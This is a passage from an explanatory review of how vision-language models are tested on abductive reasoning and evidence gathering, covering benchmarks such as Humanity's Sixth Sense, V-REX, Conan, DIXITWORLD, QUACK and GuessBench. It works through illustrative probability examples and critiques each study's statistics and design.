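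Among the abductive subdomains, reconstructing past events gained most, rising from 35% to 55% across the four pairings. Beliefs and motives rose from 32% to 49%, while hidden things and the causes of present motion each gained only eight points. This pattern is roughly as expected, because past events often leave small visible traces that a crop can make easier to see.

A model may take two things that overlap in a flat image to be at the same distance from the camera, and enlarging the image does not restore the missing depth information. When labelling the causes of errors, Claude Opus 5 attributed 102 single-answer errors and 101 errors with the tools to this mistake. The other common kinds of error fell by about a fifth to a third with the tools.

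In one task, the model must say where a lightbulb would land relative to a man's body if it fell. Without the tool, Claude Opus 5 correctly answered on all three attempts that the bulb would land behind him. With the tool, it measured the bulb's position in the image, drew a vertical line down from it and concluded that the bulb would hit his head. It had noted that the bulb would miss if it hung half a metre behind him, but dismissed the possibility after misreading the light on his forehead.

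More inspection does not always lead to better results. The Claude models took more steps on tasks they got wrong than on those they got right (a median of 81 against 67 for Claude Opus 5), perhaps because they searched more on hard tasks. Artificial Analysis' *VIALS-AA* (2026), a test on scientific images with similar tools, found almost equal scores for Claude Sonnet 5.5 (60%) and GPT-6.1 Sol (59%), though Claude Sonnet 5.5 made 3.6 times as many tool calls per task.

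Longer reasoning without tools helped some models more than others. Between the lowest and highest settings for reasoning effort, GPT-6 Astra's score rose from 39% to 50%, Claude Opus 5.5's from 39% to 45% and Gemini 3.8 Flash's from 38% to 40%. Guo and colleagues conclude that deliberation is not the main driver of success on HSS, noting that GPT-6 Astra's score on past events dropped from 64% to 50% when they raised the effort by one level. That drop is seven answers out of 50, with one attempt at each question, so it may be chance. The 11-point overall gain is less likely to be chance, and GPT-6 Astra gained about as much on the explanation tasks alone.

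For videos, the number of frames also matters. GPT-6 Astra got 34% of the video tasks right with ten frames per video and 52% with up to 500. Three other models gained six to nine points, which is within the margin of error. Even 500 frames leave gaps of more than three seconds in a 28-minute video, so a model may never see a brief gesture unless it can go back for more frames.

A model can examine an image or video more closely, but it can't see what was left out. In a photograph of a wet street, for example, it can enlarge the roofs to check whether they are dry only if they are in the frame. One HSS task shows a heap of debris and asks what caused it. GPT-6 Astra answered that an earthquake had probably toppled some gravestones, but according to the reference answer, the image does not reveal the cause and several explanations are possible.

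## What does a single-round score leave unmeasured?

A close-up photograph shows a puddle on a kitchen floor, and a model has to say where the water came from. A person standing in that kitchen would not have to answer yet. They could look around first, and doing that well takes four skills:

- choosing what to check
- changing the explanation if a check goes against it
- stopping once another check is no longer worth the effort
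- noticing when everything found so far still fits more than one cause

A single-round test measures none of these directly. The test supplies a fixed set of evidence, so the model doesn't choose what evidence to gather or when to stop. The model gives only one answer, so it has no earlier answer to revise. The answer "the dishwasher leaked" gets the same mark whether the model is nearly certain or has picked the most likely of several open possibilities.

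In *Active Reasoning in an Open-World Environment*, Xu, Jiang and colleagues (2023) made an early version of this argument against ART, Sherlock and the video test of Liang and colleagues. They also wrote that such tests offer complete information, which goes too far, since the model in the kitchen example lacks information and has no way to get more. Of the 27 datasets that Salimi and colleagues collected for AbductionBench, 21 supply all their evidence at the start. *MNIST-PRO* (2026), which presents a test in which a model uncovers a picture in small glimpses, similarly argues that most vision-language tests show the whole scene at once and so can't measure how well a model gathers information step by step.

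### Four causes of a puddle

Suppose the water has exactly one of four possible causes. Given only the photograph, the probabilities are 0.4 for a leaking dishwasher, 0.3 for a dog that tipped over its water bowl, 0.2 for rain through an open window, and 0.1 for a leaking washing machine. The best immediate answer is the dishwasher, which is right 40% of the time.

The dishwasher and the washing machine would leave soapy water, while the dog's bowl and rain from the window would leave clear water. The dishwasher and the bowl are along the left wall, and the window and the washing machine are on the right. For simplicity, we assume that every check is reliable.

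| Check | What it separates | Right after the check |
|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing | 40% |
| Is the water soapy? | Dishwasher and washing machine from dog's bowl and rain | 70% |
| Which wall is the puddle near? | Dishwasher and dog's bowl from rain and washing machine | 60% |
| What time is it on the kitchen clock? | Nothing | 40% |

The water is soapy half the time (0.4 + 0.1), and the dishwasher is then the cause in 80% of cases. The other half of the time the water is clear, and the best answer is the dog's bowl, which is right in 60% of cases. The average accuracy is 70%. A quicker way to get this figure is to add the highest probability in each group the check creates, which gives 0.4 + 0.3 = 0.7 for the soap check and 0.4 + 0.2 = 0.6 for the wall check. The soap check is better because it puts the two most likely causes in different groups.

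Two models are given the photograph. If they could check one thing, the first would check whether the water is soapy and the second would check the clock. In a single-round test, both answer "the dishwasher" and are right 40% of the time. If they could make their checks in the kitchen, the first would be right 70% of the time and the second still only 40%. A third model might check for soap, find clear water and still answer "the dishwasher". It would also be right 40% of the time, because a well-chosen check doesn't help a model that doesn't change its answer.

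The example also shows why knowing when to stop checking is a separate skill. Together, the soap and wall checks always identify the cause, since each cause fits a different pair of results. But checks take effort, so suppose we score a model by its accuracy and deduct 25 points for each check. If the water is soapy, the most likely cause is already 80% probable and the wall check can add only 20 points, so the model should stop. If the water is clear, the wall check adds 40 points, so the model should make it. After deductions, this policy averages 52.5 points, compared with 50 for always making both checks, 45 for always stopping after the soap check, and 40 for answering without any checks. A test with a fixed amount of evidence can't measure the difference between these policies.

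### Getting more out of one answer

A single round can measure the fourth skill if the test scores probabilities instead of only the chosen answer. The test could show the photograph once, ask for the probability of each cause, and compute the Brier score, which adds up the squared differences between the stated probabilities and the truth (1 for the real cause, 0 for the others). A lower score is better. In the puddle example, a model that gives 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 would average 0.70, while one that is certain of the dishwasher would average 1.20. Both models would get the same mark if the test scored only the cause they named, the dishwasher.

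A single answer can also depend on looking at an image repeatedly. *An Exam for Active Observers* (Zhang, Tao and colleagues, 2026) has 17 kinds of task designed to require this. In one, the model has to follow a tangled rope from a marked end and list the labelled points along it in order. The objects have arbitrary positions, shapes and paths so that if a model described the picture to itself once and then worked from that description, it would lose details it needed. GPT-5.5, the best model tested, solved 10.6% of the 85 items, while three people averaged 96.1%. Coding agents that could write and run their own image-processing programs solved between 25% and 51%.

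These scores, from July 2026, suggest that the models did not go back to the picture effectively, but they don't show what went wrong. In the counting tasks, a model might stop after finding five or six of ten shapes, or it might scan the whole picture but mistake two nearby shapes for one. Both the stopping error and the perception error produce a wrong count. The picture also fully determines the answers, so the tasks involve neither missing evidence nor rival explanations.

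Evaluators can also examine the reasoning a model writes before its answer. Salimi and colleagues had a language model rate written reasoning on thirteen measures, including how much of the evidence it mentions, how thoroughly it compares hypotheses and whether it leaves contradictions unresolved. They treat the text as the model's output, not as a faithful record of how it reached its answer. If a model mentions the dog's bowl, we can tell that it could think of that cause, but not whether it gave the cause any weight or would have checked the soap before the clock.

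### Which scenes survive review

A test that requires one agreed answer per item tends to exclude the scenes where these skills matter most. In Humanity's Sixth Sense, for example, reviewers dropped some draft tasks because they disagreed on the answer.

The puddle example shows how strong this effect could be. Suppose three reviewers each name a cause independently, choosing the dishwasher 40% of the time, the dog's bowl 30% of the time, and two other causes 20% and 10% of the time. All three would agree 10% of the time (0.4³ + 0.3³ + 0.2³ + 0.1³). In a clearer scene, where one cause has a probability of 0.95, they would agree about 86% of the time. If half of the drafts were like the puddle and half like the clearer scene, about one in ten of the surviving items would be like the puddle.

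Real reviewers may instead each name the most likely cause. They would then all say "the dishwasher", and the item would survive with an answer key much more definite than the evidence supports. The judge that Guo and colleagues used gives no credit for hedging, so "the dishwasher, or possibly the dog's bowl" would score zero, even though it describes the evidence better than "the dishwasher" does.

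Further checks would also add little on the surviving items. When one cause has a probability of 0.95, a perfect investigation can raise accuracy by at most five points, compared with 60 for the puddle. Test designers could keep some open scenes and make "the picture does not settle this" the right answer, as Guo and colleagues did for the heap of debris. They would need to mix these with scenes that have a definite answer, or a model could pass by giving that answer every time.

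### Storytellers and listeners

*Interactive Benchmarks* (2026) argues for testing models through interaction, but grants that single-round tests, with a fixed input and a unique reference answer, let researchers compare models under standard conditions. Single-round tests leave some skills unobserved, but this would matter less if their scores also predicted how well models do in a more open setting. Mo, Zheng and colleagues (2026) report evidence in *DIXITWORLD* that the scores do predict this.

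The test is based on Dixit, a card game with dreamlike illustrations. Each of four players holds four cards. One player, the storyteller, secretly picks a card and gives a clue to it, such as "A fleeting glimpse of a world unseen". The other three, the listeners, each add a card that might also fit the clue. The listeners then see the four cards in random order and try to pick the storyteller's. Since they can't pick their own card, each chooses among three.

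| Listeners who find the card | Storyteller's points | Listeners' points |
|---|---|---|
| All three | 0 | 3 each |
| One or two | 3 | 3 for each who found it |
| None | 0 | 2 each |

A listener also gets a point each time another player picks the listener's card. The storyteller therefore needs a clue that is neither too obvious nor too obscure.

For a listener, the clue is the observation and the cards are the hypotheses, so the listener's role tests hypothesis selection. Mo and colleagues describe the storyteller's role as hypothesis generation. That description fits less well, because the storyteller already knows the answer and produces evidence for others.

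Mo and colleagues also made a single-round quiz, in which a model gets a clue and six pictures and picks one. Across six models, quiz scores had a correlation of 0.947 with scores as listeners in the game, where 1 would be a perfect straight-line relationship and 0 none. The models rank in the same order on both, except that GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash trade the top two places. The researchers conclude that the quiz is a reliable stand-in for the listener's task.

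Six models are very few for such a conclusion. The 95% confidence interval runs from 0.65 to 0.99, and much of the correlation comes from one weak model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which scored 31% as a listener, about the same as guessing among three cards. In a check that added a seventh model, the correlation fell to 0.77 when Qwen2.5-VL-7B was left out. With the six remaining models, the 95% confidence interval is about −0.1 to 0.97. The quiz scores are also unsteady. In reruns that reshuffled the pictures, apparently with the same settings, Gemma3-27B scored between 58% and 76%, a range wide enough to move it from fifth place to first if the other models' scores stay the same.

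More data could fix the statistics, but the two tests would still be very similar. A listener in the game, like a model taking the quiz, gets one clue and makes one choice. Neither can ask for a second clue, and neither gets later evidence that might lead it to revise its choice. The tests differ mainly in who writes the clues and who picks the decoys. The correlation therefore supports using single-round tests to measure hypothesis selection, but it has no bearing on evidence seeking, which neither test involves. Mo and colleagues acknowledge that their setup does not fully capture the interactive side of abduction.

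The storyteller's role differs more from the quiz, and quiz scores are a poorer guide to it. GPT-4o came first in the quiz but only fourth as a storyteller. Storytellers scored nothing in over 78% of their rounds. In one such round, every listener picked the right card because the clue was a literal description of a knight on horseback. In another, the clue was "A forgotten trophy, watching over a curious secret", and no listener picked the right card.

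Mo and colleagues take the 78% as evidence that models can't control how ambiguous a clue is, but the listeners may be partly responsible. If three listeners each independently had a 50% chance of finding the card, one or two of them would find it in 75% of rounds. Even random guessing would give 67%. The actual figure was about 22%, so listeners usually succeeded or failed together. Clues that are far too easy or far too hard would have this effect. So would listeners that interpret clues similarly, and each match filled its four seats with copies of only one or two models.

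The quiz also shows how much is missed when a model only picks an answer. When the researchers had models rate each picture separately from 0 to 100 instead of picking one, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 76% to 60%. They also counted overconfident mistakes, in which a wrong picture was rated 70 or more. They report these as 42% to 52% of errors for the four models they analysed, but for each model this figure and the model's accuracy add up to 99% or 100%. The figure is therefore probably a share of all items, which would mean that nearly every wrong choice was overconfident.

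### The same tasks as questions and in a simulator

A more direct check is to run the same tasks both ways. *InteractiveWorld* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) did this for everyday assistance, which isn't abduction but also requires a model to gather information and respond to what it finds. In the simulator, a second AI model controls a simulated person, and the tested model sees through that person's eyes and tells them what to do. In one task, the person says that some dough is ready and will go straight into the oven, and the tested model has to step in because the dough still needs a shallow cross on top. The researchers also turned each of the 120 tasks into a single question about recorded images, which stop just before the tested model has to respond.

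Eight models took both versions. Claude Fable 5.1 came first in each, with 62% on the questions and 42% in the simulator. Claude Opus 5 was fifth on the questions but second in the simulator. The correlation between the two scores is 0.53, far below the 0.947 for Dixit. This figure is also fragile, because leaving out Claude Opus 4.8, which came last on the questions by a wide margin and sixth in the simulator, raises it to 0.89. Neither study has enough models to establish how well single-round scores predict interactive ones.

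The gap between question and simulator scores varied by type of task. On tasks about preventing a mistake, like the one with the dough, the eight models averaged 68% on the questions and 28% in the simulator. GPT-5.6 Sol dropped from 75% to 15%. Being asked whether the assistant should interrupt and what is wrong gives the model a hint that there may be a problem at that moment. In the simulator, it has to notice the moment without a hint and stay silent the rest of the time. On decision tasks, such as finding the cheaper of two offers, the averages were much closer, at 65% and 61%.

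The overall drop is partly due to a simpler reason, that a simulator task counts as a success only if everything ends up in the required state, whereas the matching question may ask only for the next step. Still, the results on preventing mistakes suggest a way that questions also help models in tests of abduction. A question about why a man isn't crossing the road identifies the fact that needs explaining, whereas an investigator often has to spot that fact first.

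### Scoring the choice of question

Researchers don't need to build a simulator to observe what a model chooses to check. *V-REX* (Fan, Liang and colleagues, 2025) uses multiple-choice questions instead. Each item has a picture and a final question, such as who is mainly responsible for a road accident. Human experts wrote a chain of smaller questions that lead up to the final question, for instance about the condition of the two vehicles.

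In the Planning task, the model picks the next question from a list of four: the experts' question and three distractors, such as how many vehicles there are. The test supplies the correct answer to whichever question the model picks, and the model then picks again. After the last pick, it answers the final question. A separate task, Following, gives the model the experts' questions in order and has it choose an answer to each. This way, the test measures choosing useful questions separately from finding the answers in the picture.

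The Planning score is the share of steps at which the model picks the experts' question. For a chain of T questions, including the final one, it is

Planning = (number of steps where the model's pick matches the experts' question) / (T − 1).

Each chain has two to six steps. In a four-step chain, a model that picks the experts' question at two of the three steps before the final question scores 67%.

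Fan and colleagues also had the models answer the final question directly, which amounts to a single-round test. Over 32 models, this direct score had a correlation of 0.858 with Planning and 0.948 with Following, so a single answer does carry some information about planning. But the models range from very small ones to GPT-5, and larger models tend to be better at both. Among the eight models of similar size, with 7 to 10 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), the correlation between direct score and Planning is only 0.24. Eight models can't fix that value precisely, though two of them come close to the pair in the puddle example:

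| Model | Final question answered directly | Planning | Final question after Planning |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-OV-7B | 57.8% | 48.0% | 60.9% |
| InternVL3-9B | 57.4% | 73.1% | 66.7% |

These two models would look equal on a single-round test. InternVL3-9B was much better at recognising which question would help, and it seems to have gained more from the answers, although the six-point gap in the last column could be due to chance.

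V-REX makes exploration easy to score by restricting it. The model only has to recognise a good question, which is much easier than thinking of one when the possible questions are unlimited. Each chain also has a set length, so the model doesn't decide when it has seen enough. And the score is all-or-nothing. In the puddle example, checking the soap adds 30 points of accuracy, checking the wall adds 20 and checking the clock adds none, but a test that accepts only the best check would give both the wall and the clock zero. Fan and colleagues mostly avoid such cases, because they had GPT-5 write distractors that sound relevant but don't help with the final question. The score therefore reflects whether a model can tell useful questions from useless ones, but is little evidence of whether it would find the most useful of several.

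The most important restriction is that the model can see the whole picture throughout. The smaller questions direct its attention to evidence it already has, so a bad choice often does little harm. When GPT-5 picked at least one wrong question, it still got the final answer right 84% of the time. A model that started with only a close-up of the puddle and chose to check the kitchen clock could not recover so easily, because the close-up would still be its only useful evidence.

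## What happens when a model must explore before answering?

In V-REX, the model could see the whole picture while it chose its questions. Conan, a detective game that Xu and colleagues built in 2023, hides most of the scene. A program called the vandal carries out a task in a two-dimensional world and leaves traces. A second program, the detective, then enters the world but sees only a small patch at a time, so it must find the traces before it can explain them.

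### A trail to a diamond

The world is a grid of 64 by 64 cells, adapted from the survival game Crafter. The vandal has to complete one of 60 tasks, such as getting a diamond, while eating, drinking and fighting off monsters to stay alive. It knows the whole map and plans its route. When several plans would work, it picks one at random, so the same goal can produce different trails. Its actions leave 32 kinds of trace, including footprints, felled trees, broken stone, blood and dead monsters. Some evidence disappears, because the vandal takes away the tools it makes and overlapping footprints blur together.

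The detective sees the 9-by-9 block of cells around it, about 2% of the grid. In one example, it follows footprints past some felled trees to a table for making tools. The only material so far is wood, so the vandal can only have made wooden tools there. Further on, the detective finds broken stone and coal. Breaking stone takes a pickaxe, so one of those tools was probably a wooden pickaxe, though it is gone. The trail ends at a broken diamond. Only an iron pickaxe can mine diamonds, so the vandal must have made one too.

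Each question has four options. Intent questions are about a single act, such as why the vandal cut down a tree. Goal questions are about the whole task, and survival questions are about how the vandal stayed alive or why it died. Xu and colleagues generated about 100,000 questions from 10,000 scenes. More than 80% are intent questions, but intent counts for half of the overall score, and goals and survival count for a quarter each.

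### Explorer, frame picker and answering model

The detective that Xu and colleagues tested has three parts. One is the explorer, a small network that learned to move around by reinforcement learning (trial and error with rewards). It receives its current view and a mask that marks the area relevant to the question. It gets 1 point for each new trace, 2 if the trace is closely related to the question, and 100 for finding them all. It loses 0.1 points for each step and another point for each action such as digging or building. A search can last up to 500 steps.

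The frame picker shortens this long walk so that the next part can handle it. It takes 30 views at even intervals between the first and last trace. This can lose evidence. If that stretch is 400 steps long, the picker takes about one view in 13, but a trace the detective passes in a straight line is visible for only about nine steps.

The answering model receives the question, the 30 views and the options, scores each option and picks the highest. Xu and colleagues trained four such models on Conan:

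- Vanilla-Trans, a small general-purpose network
- two versions of FrozenBiLM, a system for answering questions about videos, one using the language model BERT and the other the newer DeBERTa
- Flamingo-Mini, a small open imitation of DeepMind's vision-language model Flamingo

All four received the grid as codes for what each cell contains, not as pictures. A model could therefore miss a felled tree because the explorer never reached it, but not because it mistook the tree for a bush. This removes the perception errors that make tests such as Humanity's Sixth Sense hard to interpret, but it also means Conan's published scores don't measure visual skill.

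In a blind control, the models scored between 23% and 26% on goal questions, about what they would get by guessing, so the text of the questions did not reveal the answers.

### How much a perfect search helps

Xu and colleagues also replaced the trained explorer with an ideal one that follows the vandal's path. This setup is close to a full-information condition, a control run that gives the model the evidence it would otherwise have to find.

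| Answering model | Overall, trained explorer | Overall, ideal explorer | Goals, trained explorer | Goals, ideal explorer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vanilla-Trans | 28.8% | 66.1% | 25.0% | 78.4% |
| FrozenBiLM-BERT | 61.0% | 74.0% | 44.4% | 59.5% |
| FrozenBiLM-DeBERTa | 65.3% | 77.8% | 43.1% | 71.8% |
| Flamingo-Mini | 66.3% | 69.0% | 43.3% | 47.8% |

With the trained explorer, Flamingo-Mini got 86% of intent questions right but only half as many goal questions. A cut tree and a nearby table may be enough to explain one action, but the overall goal can depend on evidence at the far end of the trail.

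Using the ideal route closed about half of the gap between FrozenBiLM-DeBERTa's 43% and a perfect score on questions about goals, so missing evidence was a large part of its problem. Flamingo-Mini gained less than five points on the same questions. Vanilla-Trans reached 78% with the ideal route, so the views must have contained much more than Flamingo-Mini used, and at least 30 points of Flamingo-Mini's shortfall come from weak inference. But Vanilla-Trans learned nothing useful about goals from the trained explorer's patchy views, while the other three models scored 43% or 44% with them.

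Xu and colleagues conclude that collecting evidence seems to matter more than reasoning. That fits three of the four models, but the Flamingo-Mini results show that it depends on which model receives the evidence. The ideal explorer follows the trail in the order the vandal made it, so its views reveal not only the missing evidence but also the order of events, which a detective would normally have to infer. The answering models were also trained separately for each explorer, so part of the gain may come from training on cleaner examples.

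More evidence sometimes lowered accuracy. Xu and colleagues broke down FrozenBiLM-DeBERTa's results for 25 goals, and the model did worse on seven of them with the ideal explorer. Accuracy on getting wood rose from 36% to 96%, but accuracy on making a stone sword fell from 38% to 4%, apparently from nine right answers out of 24 to one. A stone sword and a stone pickaxe both require wood, stone and a table, and the vandal takes the finished tool with it, so the two goals may leave the same trail. If so, training probably biased the model toward another answer, and more searching would not have revealed which tool the vandal made.

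### Abduction from Deduction

A felled tree is ambiguous too, since trees in Conan supply both wood and apples. Xu and colleagues proposed a method for such cases called Abduction from Deduction. It uses knowledge of how vandals behave to predict what a vandal with each possible goal would have done, then selects the goal that makes the reconstructed actions most likely.

Let g be the vandal's goal, O what the detective has observed, and S a full history of what happened. The detective doesn't know S, so it averages over the histories that might be true:

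P(g | O) = Σ P(S | O) × P(g | S), summed over all S.

This assumes that the observations say nothing more about the goal once the full history is known. By Bayes' rule, and if all goals are equally likely beforehand, P(g | S) is proportional to P(S | g). In a world where each action has a fixed result, the probability of a history depends only on the vandal's choices:

P(S | g) ∝ π(a₁ | s₁, g) × π(a₂ | s₂, g) × …

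Here π(a | s, g) is the probability that a vandal with goal g takes action a in situation s. The "deduction" in the method's name refers to predicting actions from a goal, although the predictions are only probable.

Suppose the detective finds two felled trees and considers two goals the vandal may have had, wood for building and apples. Either vandal fells the first tree with probability 0.9. A vandal who wants wood fells a second with probability 0.8. One who wants apples does so with probability 0.4, because the first tree may have supplied enough. The vandal then either builds a table or leaves, and the probability of building a table is 0.9 for the one who wants wood and 0.1 for the one who wants apples.

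| Possible history | Probability if the goal is wood | Probability if the goal is apples | Posterior for wood |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fells two trees, builds a table | 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.648 | 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.036 | 95% |
| Fells two trees, leaves | 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.072 | 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.324 | 18% |

Having seen only the trees, the detective can't tell which history is true. The first has a probability of 63% and the second 37%, so the probability of wood is 0.63 × 95% + 0.37 × 18%, or about 67%. The detective should look for a table next, because finding one would raise the probability of wood to 95% and finding none would lower it to 18%.

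Xu and colleagues did not run this calculation in Conan because scoring every goal against every long history would have taken too long. Instead, they had the detective carry out random tasks, using the same planning rules as the vandal, and trained it to answer questions about its own runs. Another network learned to turn the detective's partial views into the same internal representation that a full history would produce. An earlier attempt to reconstruct the full history explicitly had led to scores no better than guessing.

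The shortcut relies entirely on one reconstruction. In the example, that would mean choosing the history with the table and being 95% sure of wood, when only 67% confidence is justified. It also depends on the detective and the vandal planning in exactly the same way, which a real investigator can't assume.

FrozenBiLM-BERT improved from 61% to 66% overall, almost entirely on intent questions. FrozenBiLM-DeBERTa and Flamingo-Mini stayed within 0.2 points of their earlier scores, and Vanilla-Trans fell to chance level. Accuracy on goals, which the formula infers, dropped by less than two points for all four models. With 1,000 questions, these drops may be noise, but there is no sign of a benefit. On survival questions, three models gained between one and three points.

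Jin, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *MARPLE*, tried a closely related idea with explicit simulation. Two simulated people do chores in a house, and the question is which of them did something, such as turning on the laundry. The evidence is a replay that reveals both suspects' movements step by step. At each point, a program that has learned the suspects' habits simulates each suspect's future actions 100 times and counts how often the event occurs.

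Jin and colleagues measured how much of the replay each method needed before it was 80% accurate. Two human experts needed 48%. The best simulation needed 58% in houses it had trained in and 81% in new ones, where it predicted the suspects' actions less accurately. That version also received sounds and announcements of what each suspect was about to do. A version that had only visual evidence, as the humans did, needed 85% in familiar houses and 92% in new ones. GPT-4 needed 95%, but it read text descriptions of only the latest two moments, so its result is a poor test of what it could infer from the whole replay.

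A model can score close to humans without reasoning similarly. In *Whodunnit?* (Wu, Brockbank and colleagues, 2024), people and models reconstructed events from several kinds of evidence. GPT-4V, an early vision-language model from OpenAI, came close to human accuracy overall, but its answers on individual cases barely correlated with people's. A simulation model matched the human pattern well.

### A search without a hypothesis

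In Conan, the detective explores first and answers once. No part of the system forms an explanation until exploration ends, so explanations can't guide where the detective goes. In the felled-tree example, a good investigator would check for a table because finding one or not would help distinguish between the two goals. Conan's explorer earns the same kind of reward for a trace that distinguishes between the goals as for one that fits both equally well. Xu and colleagues raised the explorer's limit from 500 steps to 5,000, but this improved performance only slightly and brought in a lot of irrelevant material.

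Xu and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and write that exploration and reasoning should be intertwined. They kept the two apart because training both together would have required much more computing power, and because when an answer is wrong, it is hard to tell which of several hundred earlier moves caused the error. So although they describe Conan as a test of multi-round inference, the results come from a long search followed by a single-round question. These results don't show whether the models would revise an explanation or stop searching at a sensible point.

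The game doesn't require this separation. A current vision-language model could choose each move, look at the result and decide when to answer. There seem to be no published Conan scores for such a model. The 2023 scores are now mainly of historical interest, partly because Flamingo-Mini's language component has only 125 million parameters.

*EscapeCraft* (2025) lets one model both search and reason. The model freely explores a three-dimensional room, looks for a way out, and then reconstructs the room's backstory from the clues it collected. GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro escaped often, but this is weak evidence of abduction because escaping mostly requires finding and using objects. Reconstructing the backstory is closer to abduction.

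### Murder mysteries with image clues

In a murder mystery game, each player receives a character's private story, and the group has to work out which of them is the killer. Each player lacks evidence that the others hold. *Collaborative Multi-Agent Scripts Generation for Enhancing Imperfect-Information Reasoning in Murder Mystery Games* (Zhong, Xie and colleagues, 2026) uses such games to test and train vision-language models. The players study their stories and clues and introduce themselves. They then question each other, write out a theory of the crime and vote. The murderer is expected to lie. Each script has 5 to 82 image clues, such as documents, maps and photographs.

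The 50 scripts and most of the measures come from an earlier test, *WhodunitBench* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2024). Some of its reasoning questions combine an image with text. In one, a picture shows that the victim's organs are mirrored, so his heart is on the right, and a text clue mentions a knife wound in the left side of the chest. Together they suggest that the knife did not kill him.

Zhong and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a small open model, on human-written and AI-generated material, first with worked examples and then with reinforcement learning.

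| Measure | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Questions on images of text | 40.6% | 77.3% |
| Questions on images mixing text and pictures | 38.7% | 62.5% |
| Multi-step reasoning questions | 37.6% | 58.4% |
| Explanation of the murderer's method and motive (out of 100) | 30.7 | 36.2 |
| Murderer identified in the final vote | 25.6% | 36.9% |

The trained model reads the clues much better, but its account of the crime is only slightly better. Since another AI model graded these accounts against a reference, the small gain is less certain than the gains on multiple-choice questions. Almost all of the improvement in voting for the right murderer came from reinforcement learning. Without that stage, the model identified the murderer 26.1% of the time.

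Zhong and colleagues also list lower voting scores for GPT-4V (24.2%), Gemini 1.5 Pro (16.9%) and Claude (19.2%). These scores are identical to the average win rates that Xie and colleagues reported in 2024, so they aren't evidence that a small trained model can beat the large models of 2026.

The 2024 results suggest where those older models had trouble. Xie and colleagues first had them investigate a deliberately simple opponent, which looks up its own role when questioned and confesses if it is under suspicion and finds that it is the murderer. GPT-4V won the most games against this opponent, but still only 25%. It correctly answered 79% of the questions on images of text and 57% of the multi-step reasoning questions. But in discussion it mentioned less than a tenth of the key clues, or a fifth when told to reason step by step. It also questioned only about a quarter of the characters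 whose private stories contained crucial evidence.

Xie and colleagues note that their evaluation mixes interaction with reasoning, so it is hard to tell which one caused a loss. They suggest giving the key clues directly to the innocent players, which would be the murder-mystery counterpart of Conan's ideal explorer. Without that test, the results don't establish that GPT-4V could reason but couldn't investigate.

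The two papers also use different criteria for a good question. Xie and colleagues give credit for questioning a character who knows something important. During training, Zhong and colleagues give full credit for questioning the murderer and half credit for questioning anyone else. Questioning the murderer may produce a useful contradiction, but an honest witness who saw the murderer leave the room would often be more informative. A model trained on the second rule could learn to keep questioning its prime suspect instead of looking for evidence that distinguishes between the suspects.

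*VeriScene* (2026) gives the model all the evidence at the start, so it doesn't have to search. Its 25 synthetic crime scenes come with photographs and witness statements, from which the model must reconstruct what physically happened. The 20 scenes reserved for evaluation have 111 photographs and 53 statements, 33 of them unreliable. The model can't fail by questioning the wrong person, but it still has to decide which statements to believe.

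### Finding the impostor

*QUACK* (Yuan, Song and colleagues, 2026) tested much newer models in a game similar to *Among Us*. Six players move around a map of ten rooms. Five are Geese, who have chores to complete, and one is a Duck, who secretly kills them. Each player sees a map showing its own position, a picture of its current room, and a text summary. When someone finds a body or calls a meeting, the players discuss what they saw and vote on whom to eject.

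GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7 played 270 games in various combinations. When the players ejected someone, it was the Duck 69.1% of the time. Picking at random from the other five players would be right 20% of the time, and somewhat more often once a few players had died. GPT-5.5 did best as the Geese, with 75.6%.

Yuan and colleagues checked what the players said as well as how they voted. GPT-5.5 broke each statement into separate claims, and a program compared these with the game's record of who was where. A human reviewer agreed with 199 of 200 sampled results. Of the Geese's checkable claims about where they had been or whom they had seen, 15.1% contradicted their own movements. One Goose reported seeing a player who was already dead.

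Missing evidence does not fully explain these errors, because each model received a running record of the rooms it had visited and the players it had met. The models sometimes misreported evidence they had found, and other players then had to reason from those reports. In 43.4% of accusations, someone else had already named the same suspect in that meeting. Another 45.0% rested on something the accuser had seen, and the remaining 11.5% had neither kind of support.

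An accusation can be right for bad reasons, which can't be seen from the vote alone. GPT-5.5 won 81% of its games as the Geese, yet 12% of its accusations had no support and 16% of its checkable location and sighting claims were false. Players also failed to eject the Duck after about a quarter of the meetings in which it told a lie that the game record could disprove. That doesn't always mean they reasoned badly, since a lie that contradicts the full record may be consistent with everything the Geese saw.

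QUACK gives its players more freedom than Conan's detective had, because the same model moves, talks and votes. But the Geese can also win by finishing their chores, so much of their movement is unrelated to testing suspicions. The images also matter little. In 30 games, Yuan and colleagues removed them and gave GPT-5.5 only the text summary, which already lists the players and bodies in the room. The model planned its routes slightly less efficiently and still made false claims and unsupported accusations.

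## Can models ask for the evidence they lack?

An investigator who can't search a scene can still question someone who knows it. Zhou, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *From Passive to Active Reasoning*, built a text-only test of this skill called AR-Bench. The model starts with only some of the facts it needs and has 25 rounds of questions in which to find the rest. There are three tasks:

- In detective cases, the model questions five suspects in a murder and then names the killer.
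- In situation puzzles, it asks yes/no questions to explain a strange story. In one, a woman's best friend receives a letter from her dated a week after her funeral.
- In guessing numbers, it looks for a secret four-digit number with no repeated digits. After each guess, a program reports how many digits are in the right place and how many belong elsewhere in the number.

GPT-4o found only 35% of the secret numbers, and undergraduates did far better. A program that plays this game perfectly never needs more than seven guesses, so GPT-4o had plenty of chances to gather evidence. It failed partly because it misread the feedback, which happened in 61% of the number games it lost. Zhou and colleagues also gave Llama-3.1-70B 100 rounds instead of 25, but its success rate on numbers rose only from 8% to 18%.

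### Eight images and ten turns

*When Seeing Is not Enough* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduced GuessBench, which tests whether vision-language models can ask for the evidence they lack. Liu and colleagues presented the work at ACL, a major conference on language technology, in July 2026. The test resembles the board game *Guess Who?*. The model sees eight images but isn't told which one is the target. It can ask yes/no questions for up to ten turns, and it names an image when it is ready to guess.

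In one published game, a model called MiMo-VL saw eight living rooms and asked whether the target contained a bookshelf. The answer was no, which ruled out two images. Questions about a single armchair, a large red sofa and exposed ceiling ducts then reduced the remaining six to five, three and finally one. MiMo-VL still asked whether the coffee table was round before it named that image. This extra check seems reasonable even though only one image remained, because the model's written reasoning shows that it had just counted two eliminated images as still possible before correcting itself.

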